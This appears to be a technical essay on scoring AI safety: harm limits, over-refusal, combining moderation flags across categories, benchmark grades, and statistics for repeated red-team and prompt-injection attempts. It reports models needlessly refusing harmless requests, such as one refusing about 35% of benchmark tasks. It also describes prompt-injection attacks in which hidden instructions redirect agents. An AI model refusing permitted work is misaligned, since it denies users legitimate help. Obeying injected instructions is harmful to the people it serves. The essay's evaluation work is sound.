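Refusing is an easy way to meet a harm limit. If the limit applies to the average, each refusal with a very low harm score also allows a harmful response to another prompt. Peng and colleagues warn that this can make a policy too restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others. In their tests, Safe RLHF lowered both models' helpfulness scores, which fits the warning, but they didn't report how often the models refused.

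The most direct measurement comes from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound harmful. Pandit and colleagues gave these prompts to a Safe RLHF policy, and human judges found that it had rightly answered 221 harmless requests. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 18. The cost model's false alarms had therefore not taught the policy to refuse every request that sounded harmful.

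Needless refusal also occurs without an explicit limit. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes how training a model to refuse harmful prompts can spread refusal to harmless prompts on the same topic. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models were more likely to reject harmless questions closer in meaning to the phrases that triggered refusals. In the same study, training on harmless examples that resemble those triggers greatly reduced needless refusals, and the models still resisted jailbreaks. A developer using a harm limit could add similar harmless prompts to the training data, so that refusing them lowers the policy's helpfulness score.

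### When every response fails

The correctness gate in the previous section teaches a policy nothing on problems it never solves, because every failing response gets zero. Llama 2's gate avoids this problem by giving failing responses their own safety scores, so the policy can learn which of them is least unsafe. The penalties in Safe RLHF and the rectified method also grow with the cost, so reducing a cost from 8 to 4 lowers the penalty even though the response is still harmful.

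Tail objectives have a different problem. When a policy is trained on only the worst 10% of responses, the other 90% don't directly influence it. None of these studies measured how often a limit left a policy without a useful signal, so the advantage of a graded penalty here is an inference. It suggests training on graded penalties and keeping the strict pass mark for the release test.

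## How should harm scores be combined across categories?

A single response should count as harmful if it violates the policy in any one category, because low harm scores in the other categories don't undo the harm. No single number is enough to judge a whole system, because the average failure rate can hide one dangerous category and the worst observed rate tends to be an overestimate. Developers should publish every category's rate with its uncertainty, set separate limits for the most serious harms, and use the average only as a summary.

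Combining harm scores across categories takes two separate steps. The first is to decide from a response's category scores whether that response fails. The second is to combine the categories' failure rates, where a failure rate is the share of responses that fail.

### Flagging one response

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation service, describes the usual rule for the first step. The current model scores a text or image from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, such as harassment, violence and instructions for self-harm. Each score measures the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, not how serious the content is. The model also flags each category it classifies as violated, and OpenAI's code library defines the overall flag as true if any category is flagged. If all the categories had the same threshold, this would be the minimum rule, because it would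 amount to comparing the highest harm score with that threshold.

OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film. It scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and less than 0.003 in each of the other eleven categories. The violence score alone triggers the overall flag. The mean of the 13 scores is only 0.10, because most of the categories don't apply to the frame.

Human annotators follow the same rule for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an association of companies and researchers. In *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduces the benchmark, annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any of twelve hazard categories, even if that category differs from the prompt's.

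*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) also uses the maximum within a category. It scores each response from 0 to 2 on both legitimization (treating the harmful act as acceptable) and enablement (helping someone carry it out). In most categories, a response fails if either score is 2. Suppose one response condemns an attack but gives usable instructions, scoring 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, while another neutrally describes common knowledge and scores 1 on both. Both responses average 1, but only the first fails.

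### False alarms add up

The price of this rule is that every added category is another chance to flag a harmless response. If twelve categories each flag 1% of harmless responses, independently of one another, the share with at least one flag is

1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%.

If 10 out of 10,000 responses are harmful, human reviewers would have to check about 1,135 false alarms. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%, each category could flag only 0.08% of harmless responses.

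Real categories overlap, which changes the total share of harmless responses that get flagged. If each of twelve categories flags 1% of harmless responses, the total is 1% when they all flag the same ones and 12% when no response is flagged twice. OpenAI has separate categories for violence and graphic violence, so its false alarms probably overlap a good deal.

Stricter thresholds also miss more harm. Suppose scores in a category are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for harmless responses and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless responses catches 75% of harmful ones. If the threshold is raised so that it flags only 0.08% of harmless responses, it catches 44% of harmful ones.

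A developer can allow more false alarms in the gravest category than in the others. With 0.5% for that category and 0.045% for each of the other eleven, the total still can't exceed 1%, and the gravest category would catch 66% of harmful responses in this example. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer considered a similar approach, with no tolerance for sexual content involving minors and more for other sexual or violent images. OpenAI's service returns a score for each category, so a developer can set separate thresholds for text. But it checks images for only some categories. According to the guide, an image sent without text scores 0 for sexual content involving minors, so no threshold for that category would catch it. OpenAI warns that thresholds may need recalibrating when it updates the model. It also advises developers to treat the results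 as signals instead of blocking automatically, because the service can flag a safe refusal that discusses harmful content.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much flags can reduce a model's usefulness. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that the model has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train another). *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. The model flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to an older model. With only three domains, the breadth of each classifier probably mattered more than the number of classifiers.

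### What the average hides

Suppose a system fails on 12% of prompts about weapons and on none in eleven other categories. Its average failure rate across categories is 1%, the same as that of a system that fails on 1% of prompts in every category. But the first system is far more useful to someone who wants a weapon, and its lack of failures in other categories, such as defamation, doesn't reduce that danger.

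Attackers can choose the weakest category. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates that finding a reliable attack on Grok 4.5 cost $58 if it had to work in every domain tested, but $24 for cybersecurity alone.

Failure rates in individual categories can be far from the average. Maple and colleagues gave eight models 24 plain prompts in each of eleven categories. The models failed on 11.08% of the prompts overall, but on 1.56% in violent crimes and 20.31% in sexual content. Rewriting the prompts as jailbreaks raised the overall rate by 7.57 percentage points, but the rate rose by 15.11 points in violent crimes and fell by 2.64 points in sexual content.

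### What the worst category exaggerates

Reporting the highest category rate would reveal the weapons problem, but that rate is biased upward. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 2% in all twelve categories, and a developer tests each with 100 prompts. By chance, some categories will show one failure and others three or four. The highest observed rate will average about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate. With 1,000 prompts per category, it would average about 2.8%.

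Small samples make the bias even larger. With Maple and colleagues' 24 prompts in each of eleven categories, each failure adds 4.2 points to a category's rate, so a model with a true rate of 2% in every category would have a worst measured rate of about 7% on average. The worst rate for the same model also tends to be higher on benchmarks with more categories, so worst rates aren't comparable across benchmarks.

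The evaluator's errors can also decide which category looks worst. On human-labelled responses, Maple and colleagues' automatic evaluator wrongly failed 37.9% of acceptable responses and wrongly passed 16.4% of violating ones. Those rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because an evaluator with them would fail at least 37.9% of any set of responses, and this one failed only 18.65% even under attack. Its error rates must therefore vary with the kind of response. If they also vary between categories, the category that looks worst may be the one the evaluator judges least accurately, and testing more prompts won't correct that.

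### Better estimates for each category

A confidence interval shows how much of a category's rate could be chance, but the interval for the worst category needs to be wider than usual. For 5 failures in 100 prompts, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's method) runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. In the example with twelve equal categories, this interval excludes the true rate of 2% because the developer has picked the unluckiest category. For all twelve intervals to contain their true rates 95% of the time, each needs a confidence level of about 99.6%. The worst category's interval then runs from 1.5% to 15.3%, which includes the true rate.

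Larger samples narrow the confidence intervals, but measuring rare failures takes many prompts. If 100 prompts produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

Partial pooling uses the other categories to improve the estimate for each one. It moves a category's observed rate towards the average of all the categories, by more when the sample is small:

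estimate = average + w · (observed rate − average),

w = (variance of the true rates) / (variance of the true rates + sampling variance).

Suppose one category has an observed rate of 5%, the average across categories is 2%, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With 100 prompts, the sampling variance is about 1.96 squared percentage points, so w, the weight on the observed rate, is 1/2.96, or 0.34, and the estimate is 3.0%. With 1,000 prompts, w is 0.84 and the estimate is 4.5%.

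Pooling could hide a real problem if the developer assumed that categories hardly differ. In the example with 12% in one category and none in eleven others, assuming that the true rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across categories would reduce the 12% to about 6.5%, given 100 prompts per category. Estimating that standard deviation from the twelve observed rates would reduce it only to about 11%. Even so, a developer should publish the raw rates beside the pooled ones, especially for grave harms, where there may be little reason to expect a category to resemble the others.

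### How AILuminate grades systems

AILuminate calculates a system's overall score as the share of all its responses that violate the standard. The official test has 1,000 prompts in each of twelve categories, so the overall score equals the unweighted average of the category rates. AILuminate also grades each category separately.

*AILuminate* explains why it uses both an overall grade and category grades. The overall grade is for non-technical people facing a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy or release a system. The category grades help people reason about a system's strengths and weaknesses. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the large number of prompts per category makes this profile of strengths and weaknesses possible. MLCommons (2026) now plans a single risk label for decision-makers and non-specialists.

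The overall grade is also the one that other publications repeat. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, for example, states in its chapter highlights that several leading models were rated "Very Good" or "Good", but omits the category grades there.

The grades compare a system with a reference built from the two best small open models. A system is "Good" if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and "Poor" if it has at least three times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which is 0.1%. In one category, that allows one violation in 1,000 prompts. For the overall grade, it allows 12 in 12,000, and all 12 could be in the same category.

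The reference failure rate differs between categories. In MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)*, a sample report, "Good" covers failure rates from 12.2% to 36.6% for weapons of mass destruction, but from 5.6% to 16.7% for hate. A system that failed on 30% of weapons prompts would be "Good" in that category, while one that failed on 20% of hate prompts would be only "Fair". The cutoff for weapons is more lenient because the reference models failed more often there, not because weapons were judged to matter less. The automatic evaluator counts too many responses as violations, so the true rates are probably lower.

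Another weakness of category grades is that AILuminate assigns each violation to the category of the prompt, even when, for example, a prompt about defamation produces a response that helps with a crime. This can distort the category rates but doesn't affect the overall rate.

### HELM Safety and Anthropic's system card

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) averaged over benchmarks instead of categories. They ran 24 models on five safety benchmarks, scaled each result from 0 to 1, and took the mean. They chose the benchmarks to cover distinct risks, but gave no separate reason for weighting them equally.

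The five benchmarks cover six kinds of risk unevenly, so weighting the benchmarks equally does not weight the risks equally. Violence appears in four of them, while fraud, deception, harassment and sexual content each appear in two. One of the five, XSTest, also measures needless refusal, so a model can raise its safety average by answering more harmless questions.

Averaging the benchmark scores was still better than pooling all the questions. BBQ, a test of social bias, has 58,492 questions, and AnthropicRedTeam has 38,961 attacks. Together they would have made up 99% of a pooled score, while SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 blunt requests for serious harm, would have made up only 0.1%. But an average can hide a weak result. A model that scored 0.5 on HarmBench, the hardest of the five, and 1 on the others would average 0.9. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* now lists the SimpleSafetyTests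 benchmark as saturated, so it adds nearly the same amount to every strong model's average.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports an overall rate for some tests and separate rates for others. For single harmful requests, it pools prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5.

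Anthropic reports that most of this gap came from one area, illegal substances. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, that area must have dropped by at least 13 points to account for more than half of the 1.67-point gap. A reader who saw only the overall rates would have inferred a slight decline in every area.

For longer conversations, Anthropic gives a separate rate for each area and no overall figure. Each area has its own grading guide, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas. The model responded appropriately in 84% of the child safety conversations (plus or minus 6 points) and 60% of those about suicide and self-harm (plus or minus 14). The lower figure may reflect worse behaviour, stricter grading or harder conversations. Taking the minimum would be as misleading as taking the mean, because both assume the rates are on a common scale.

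### Severity

All these averages treat all failures as equally severe. A rude answer about a religious group and a working recipe for nerve gas each add one failure to AILuminate's overall count. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79% reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates and ignore severity.

*AILuminate* distinguishes a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Its categories cover hazards and, according to the paper, were not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm. That is a fair defence of the benchmark, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the risk.

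One approach is to weight the categories. Ideally the total would be the expected harm:

sum over categories of (number of requests) · (failure rate) · (average harm per failure).

Benchmarks measure only the failure rate. The number of requests depends on who uses the product, and the harm per failure depends on what people do with the answer. For mass-casualty weapons, there are too few cases to estimate that harm well, and reasonable guesses could differ by a factor of a thousand.

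Large weights also magnify the effect of chance on the total. If weapons have a weight of 1,000 and every other category has a weight of 1, one more weapons failure raises the total as much as 1,000 more failures elsewhere. The most serious categories therefore need the largest samples. As with any weighted sum, a large enough drop in hate failures could also offset a small increase in weapons failures.

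The alternative is to set a separate limit for each category, such as 0.1% for weapons and 3% for hate, and release the system only if it meets them all. A good score in one category then can't make up for a failure in another. The developer still has to judge severity, but doesn't have to decide how many insults are as harmful as one nerve gas recipe.

Separate limits bring back the problem of false alarms. If a system meets all twelve limits but each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the system will fail at least one test 46% of the time. Retesting only the failed categories until they pass would also let through bad systems. It is better to set the sample sizes and confidence levels before testing, taking into account the total chance of a wrong rejection.

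Categories are also a crude guide to severity. AILuminate's category of nonviolent crimes includes threats, drug offences and hacking, and some kinds of hacking do far more damage than others. Scoring the severity of each response would capture these differences, and *AILuminate* lists a graded scale as a possible improvement. Developers can also adjust the pass mark for single responses. For example, Maple and colleagues' standard is stricter about child sexual exploitation, where fictional framing is no excuse and annotators don't assume good intentions.

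For most developers, it seems best to set firm limits on the few categories where one failure could be catastrophic and use a weighted average for the rest. Users might accept a slight increase in rude answers in exchange for fewer privacy violations, but few would accept more help with weapons in exchange for a reduction in either.

### What each rule rewards

The choice of rule also affects which category a developer works on. Suppose a system fails on 1% of weapons prompts, 4% of self-harm prompts and 10% of hate prompts, and the developer has time to halve one of these rates. The severity weights in the table are 100, 10 and 1, and the separate limits are 0.5%, 5% and 12%.

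| Rule | Halve weapons failures | Halve self-harm failures | Halve hate failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, now 5% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Worst category, now 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Severity-weighted average, now 1.35% | 0.90% | 1.17% | 1.31% |
| Separate limits, now failing on weapons | Passes | Still fails | Still fails |

Averaging the categories and using only the worst one both favour reducing harm in the hate category, where the rate is highest. Severity weights and separate limits favour the weapons category. Once the system meets its limits, they give no reason to improve further, while the weighted average still does.

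Grades with wide bands give the most credit for crossing a boundary. Under the cutoffs in the sample AILuminate report, reducing hate failures from 17% to 16% raises the hate grade from "Fair" to "Good". Reducing weapons failures from 36% to 13% prevents 23 times as many failures but leaves the weapons grade at "Good", so a developer working only for better grades would choose to reduce hate failures.

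Every rule in the table would also give a perfect result to a system that refused everything. MLCommons acknowledges that such a system could pass AILuminate, which doesn't test usefulness. Anthropic reports needless refusals separately. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests without a system prompt and 0.34% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer site. The same prompt raised the harmless response rate from 94.67% to 99.53%. Averaging the two rates would have hidden the fact that safety improved while needless refusals rose slightly.

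## How should red-team scores be combined across attempts?

Developers should report how often a single attempt produces a harmful output, and how many targets yield a harmful output at least once in a realistic number of attempts. The first number is useful for assessing accidental harm, and the second for assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Two systems with the same success rate per attempt can differ by a factor of 60 on the second number when each target gets 100 attempts. A judge that wrongly flags one in 100 harmless outputs can hide most of that difference.

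### Three numbers from one set of trials

A target is one thing that red-teamers try to make a system do, such as answer a particular harmful request. Suppose they make several attempts at each of many targets, and a judge scores every output. From the same results they can calculate:

- the per-attempt rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed
- the k-attempt rate, which is the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds
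- the expected maximum, which is the highest harm score among k attempts at a target, averaged over the targets.

The last two apply the minimum rule to attempts by keeping only the worst result for each target, then take a mean over targets.

The per-attempt rate can be calculated by pooling all attempts or by averaging the targets' rates, and *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, distinguishes the two. If 10 of 100 attempts succeed at one target and none of 900 succeed at another, the pooled rate is 1% and the average is 5%. The two rates are equal when every target gets the same number of attempts.

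Reporting the worst of k outputs goes back at least to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which tested whether language models continue the start of a sentence with toxic text. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and the paper reported their expected maximum toxicity and the probability that at least one scored 0.5 or higher. Even for non-toxic prompts, that probability was near or above 50% for all five models. If every prompt carried the same risk, a model would reach 50% with only 2.7% of its continuations being toxic. *GLaM* (2021) also looked at batches of 25 and found that mild prompts were very likely to produce at least one continuation that most people would call toxic.

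The expected maximum measures severity, which the k-attempt rate does not, but it also rises with k even if the system stays the same. If harm scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum would be 0.5 for one attempt and 0.96 for 25.

### Two systems with the same average

If each attempt at a target succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

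1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose system A produces a harmful output 1% of the time on every target. System B always does so on one target in 100 and never on the others.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt rate | 1% | 1% |
| 10-attempt rate | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100-attempt rate | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000-attempt rate | almost 100% | 1% |

For accidents, the two systems are equally bad. If a million users each make one request, spread evenly over the targets, either system will produce about 10,000 harmful outputs. The per-attempt rate is the right measure because the expected number of failures is that rate multiplied by the number of requests.

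An attacker who wants one particular output and can try 100 times will probably get it from A, but will get it from B only if that output is the one weak target. An attacker who would accept any harmful output is certain to succeed against B by trying each of the 100 targets once. B is easier to repair, since a developer who finds the weak target can concentrate on it.

The number of attempts should also reflect how soon the attacker would be stopped. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker blocked. Against system A, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding at a given target is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 · 0.1), or about 9%, instead of near certainty.

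### How developers report the numbers

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 contains a real pair of systems like A and B. Both were tested for prompt injection, in which instructions meant to redirect an AI agent are hidden in material it reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. In coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. In computer use, 0.54% succeeded, but all the successes were in one of 14 scenarios.

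If every scenario carried the same risk, we would expect successes in about 27 of the 40 coding scenarios and 9 of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The computer-use result is close to system B. About 15 attempts succeeded, so the one weak scenario failed roughly 7.5% of the time.

Anthropic also reports an outside benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which built it together with other developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It gives the probability that an attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic lists 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2% at 15 attempts.

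A single-attempt figure can be misleading. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt on every target had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would have been 99%, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

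A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for several attempt counts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.x.

A k-attempt rate can also become useless when k is too large. In September, Anthropic tested Opus 5 in coding against a stronger attacker, again with 200 attempts per scenario. Filters that look for hidden instructions cut the per-attempt rate from 90.93% to 18.21%. The attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, so the 200-attempt rate stayed at 100%. Rates at 1, 5 and 20 attempts would have shown the improvement.

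### Estimating the rate from a limited number of attempts

Suppose a developer has made n attempts at a target and c of them succeeded. An estimate of the chance that k attempts would include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the record were all failures. With 100 attempts and one success, the estimate for k = 50 is 50%, because half of all sets of 50 contain the success. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repeated experiments is correct.

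Putting the observed rate, c/n, into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result that is too low on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the same example, this method gives 39%. With 100 attempts per target, it would put system A's 100-attempt rate at about 47% on average, when the true rate is 63%. Using the pooled rate of 1% for every target is no better, since it gives B the same 63% as A.

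The unbiased formula needs at least k recorded attempts. With fewer, the shortcut fails badly because it treats any target without an observed success as impossible to break. From 100 attempts per target, it would predict that A's rate after 1,000 attempts is still about 63%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate by estimating how the success probabilities vary across targets. They assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If Rₙ is the measured n-attempt rate, their main estimate for a larger number N is

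1 − (1 − Rₙ) · (n/N)^α.

A small α means that many targets almost never fail, so the rate rises slowly. If 60% of targets fail within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 84% will fail within 1,000.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they estimated the 1,000-attempt rate with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the 15th, so a developer who compared only single attempts would have worried about the wrong one.

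Treating repeated attempts as independent also makes results look more precise than they are. If system B gets 100 attempts at each of 100 targets, a standard 95% interval based on 10,000 independent attempts runs from 0.8% to 1.2%. But the data contain one weak target out of 100, and the interval for that proportion runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. *Cortex* therefore resamples whole targets instead of single attempts. It also counts an attack that adapts over several steps as one trial, because the steps aren't independent.

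### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

More traffic brings new prompts as well as repeated ones. A test may use 1,000 prompts, while a deployed model may receive billions a day, so a one-in-a-million prompt matters even though the test will almost certainly miss it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how dangerous such prompts will be. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even when no response in the test does. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how the top probabilities should grow. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then

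−log(−log Q(n))

should rise in a straight line with log n, once n is large. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it.

For example, suppose the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend follows a straight line on a log-log plot, the exponent shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The one-in-100,000 prompt would therefore have a probability of about 1.7%.

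In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful statement rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

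The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. Underestimating the danger is the more worrying mistake before a release, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

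A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful content. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one response is harmful when each query gets one response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, as in system A. All the forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. That is plausible for ordinary users over a short period, but much less plausible for attackers, who change their prompts when the old ones fail. The experiments also covered only deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test.

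### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support their conclusions. They compare the problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another, which would be unfair however large the trial was.

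Success rates can be used to compare the safety of two systems only if they estimate the same kind of quantity accurately. This requires tests with the same goals, comparable prompts, judges that are equally accurate on both systems, and the same way of combining attempts.

One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method counted as successful if at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the older one got a single response. A method that works on 1% of attempts would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so we can't tell from these rates which method is more effective.

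To test how much repetition alone could achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B Chat a set of unmodified requests 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study that also counted the best of about 50 attempts reported 88% for the most successful of 17 specialized methods and under 60% for most of the others. The judges differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new method should at least beat plain repetition.

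Another experiment compared 49 sampling settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% for most of them, but the 49-attempt rate varied much more. Some settings concentrated the successes in a few prompts, as in system B, and others spread them over many, as in system A.

Prompts can also make a comparison invalid. The earlier study included ten requests about political activities that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly violate it, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts provides little evidence about a model's safety.

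The same model can get different scores when the test setup changes. Anthropic's benchmark figure for Opus 5 at 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Between the two tests, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. The later test also let safety classifiers pass some requests to an older model. Because of these changes, the higher percentage alone doesn't show that Opus 5 had become less safe.

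### Small judge errors add up

If a judge catches a share t of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the expected per-attempt rate is

t · p + f · (1 − p).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still compare them wrongly. In their example, both systems fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge produces more false alarms on one system and misses more harm on the other. They also cite a published case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared easier to attack than Claude Haiku under one judge (40% against 24%) but harder under another (36% against 64%).

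False alarms distort the combined score more when one successful attempt is enough to count as a success overall, just as best-of-n search favours responses that a reward model overrates. The table assumes a judge that catches every harmful output but also has a 1% chance of flagging each harmless one, independently of the others.

| System | Per-attempt rate: true | Per-attempt rate: measured | 100-attempt rate: true | 100-attempt rate: measured |
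|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 63% | 87% |
| B | 1% | 2% | 1% | 64% |
| Never fails | 0% | 1% | 0% | 63% |

A perfectly safe system would appear to fail on 63% of targets, the same as A's true rate. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would give it a 100-attempt rate of 9.5%. Missed harm affects B less than A. If the judge missed half of all harmful outputs and made no false alarms, A's measured 100-attempt rate would fall from 63% to 39%, while B's would still be 1% because 100 attempts give the judge many chances to catch the failure.

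In practice, false alarms may cluster on certain targets, such as those where a safe answer has to mention the dangerous subject. If they do, they accumulate more slowly over attempts, but more attempts won't remove them.

One remedy is to check every apparent success again, as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) does. If a second judge also flags 1% of harmless outputs and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, both will flag a harmless output only once in 10,000. The chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless outputs then drops from 63% to 1%. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, the chance is still 39%. When an attack tries to make a model take an action, a program can often check whether the action happened, which avoids much of the problem. Anthropic does this in its browser tests, where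 code in the test environment verifies whether the hidden instruction took effect.

### Training on red-team scores

When developers train a policy to resist attacks, they must also decide how much weight to give each attack. Suppose the training set contains 100 attacks. One succeeds half the time and the other 99 succeed 1% of the time, so the average success rate is 1.49%. Stopping the strong attack completely would lower the average by 0.5 points, while stopping all the weak ones would lower it by 0.99 points. Training on the average therefore rewards stopping the weak attacks more. But an attacker who knows which attack works best will use that one and succeed half the time.

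Training on the worst attack gives the policy full credit for lowering that attack's success rate. But it is sensitive to noise, as is training on the worst harm category. If each of 100 attacks has a true success rate of 1% and the developer tries each one 20 times, there is about an 82% chance that at least one will appear to succeed 10% of the time or more. The policy would then train against whichever attack succeeded most often by chance, or whichever one the judge scored incorrectly.

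The average of the worst ten attacks is a reasonable compromise. In the example with one strong attack, this average is 5.9%, and the strong attack contributes 5 percentage points. It also depends less on any single estimate. Chittepu and colleagues' results with harm limits offer some indirect support, although their method puts extra weight on the worst responses rather than the worst attacks.

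The k-attempt rate makes a poor training signal for targets that fail often. A small reduction in a target's failure probability p lowers its k-attempt rate by

k · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

times as much. With k = 100, this factor is 37 at p = 1% but only 0.003 at p = 10%. Reducing a target's failure rate from 50% to 40% would therefore earn practically nothing, even though it prevents a fifth of the harmful outputs. The per-attempt rate gives credit for that improvement, so it is a better signal early in training. The k-attempt rate becomes more useful once failures are rare.

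Neither approach protects against attacks missing from the training set. When Anthropic replaced its coding attacker with the stronger version, the per-attempt rate for Fable 5.1 without the extra filters rose from 9.26% to 56.87% on the same 40 scenarios. Developers should therefore keep some attacks out of training and use them only for the release test.
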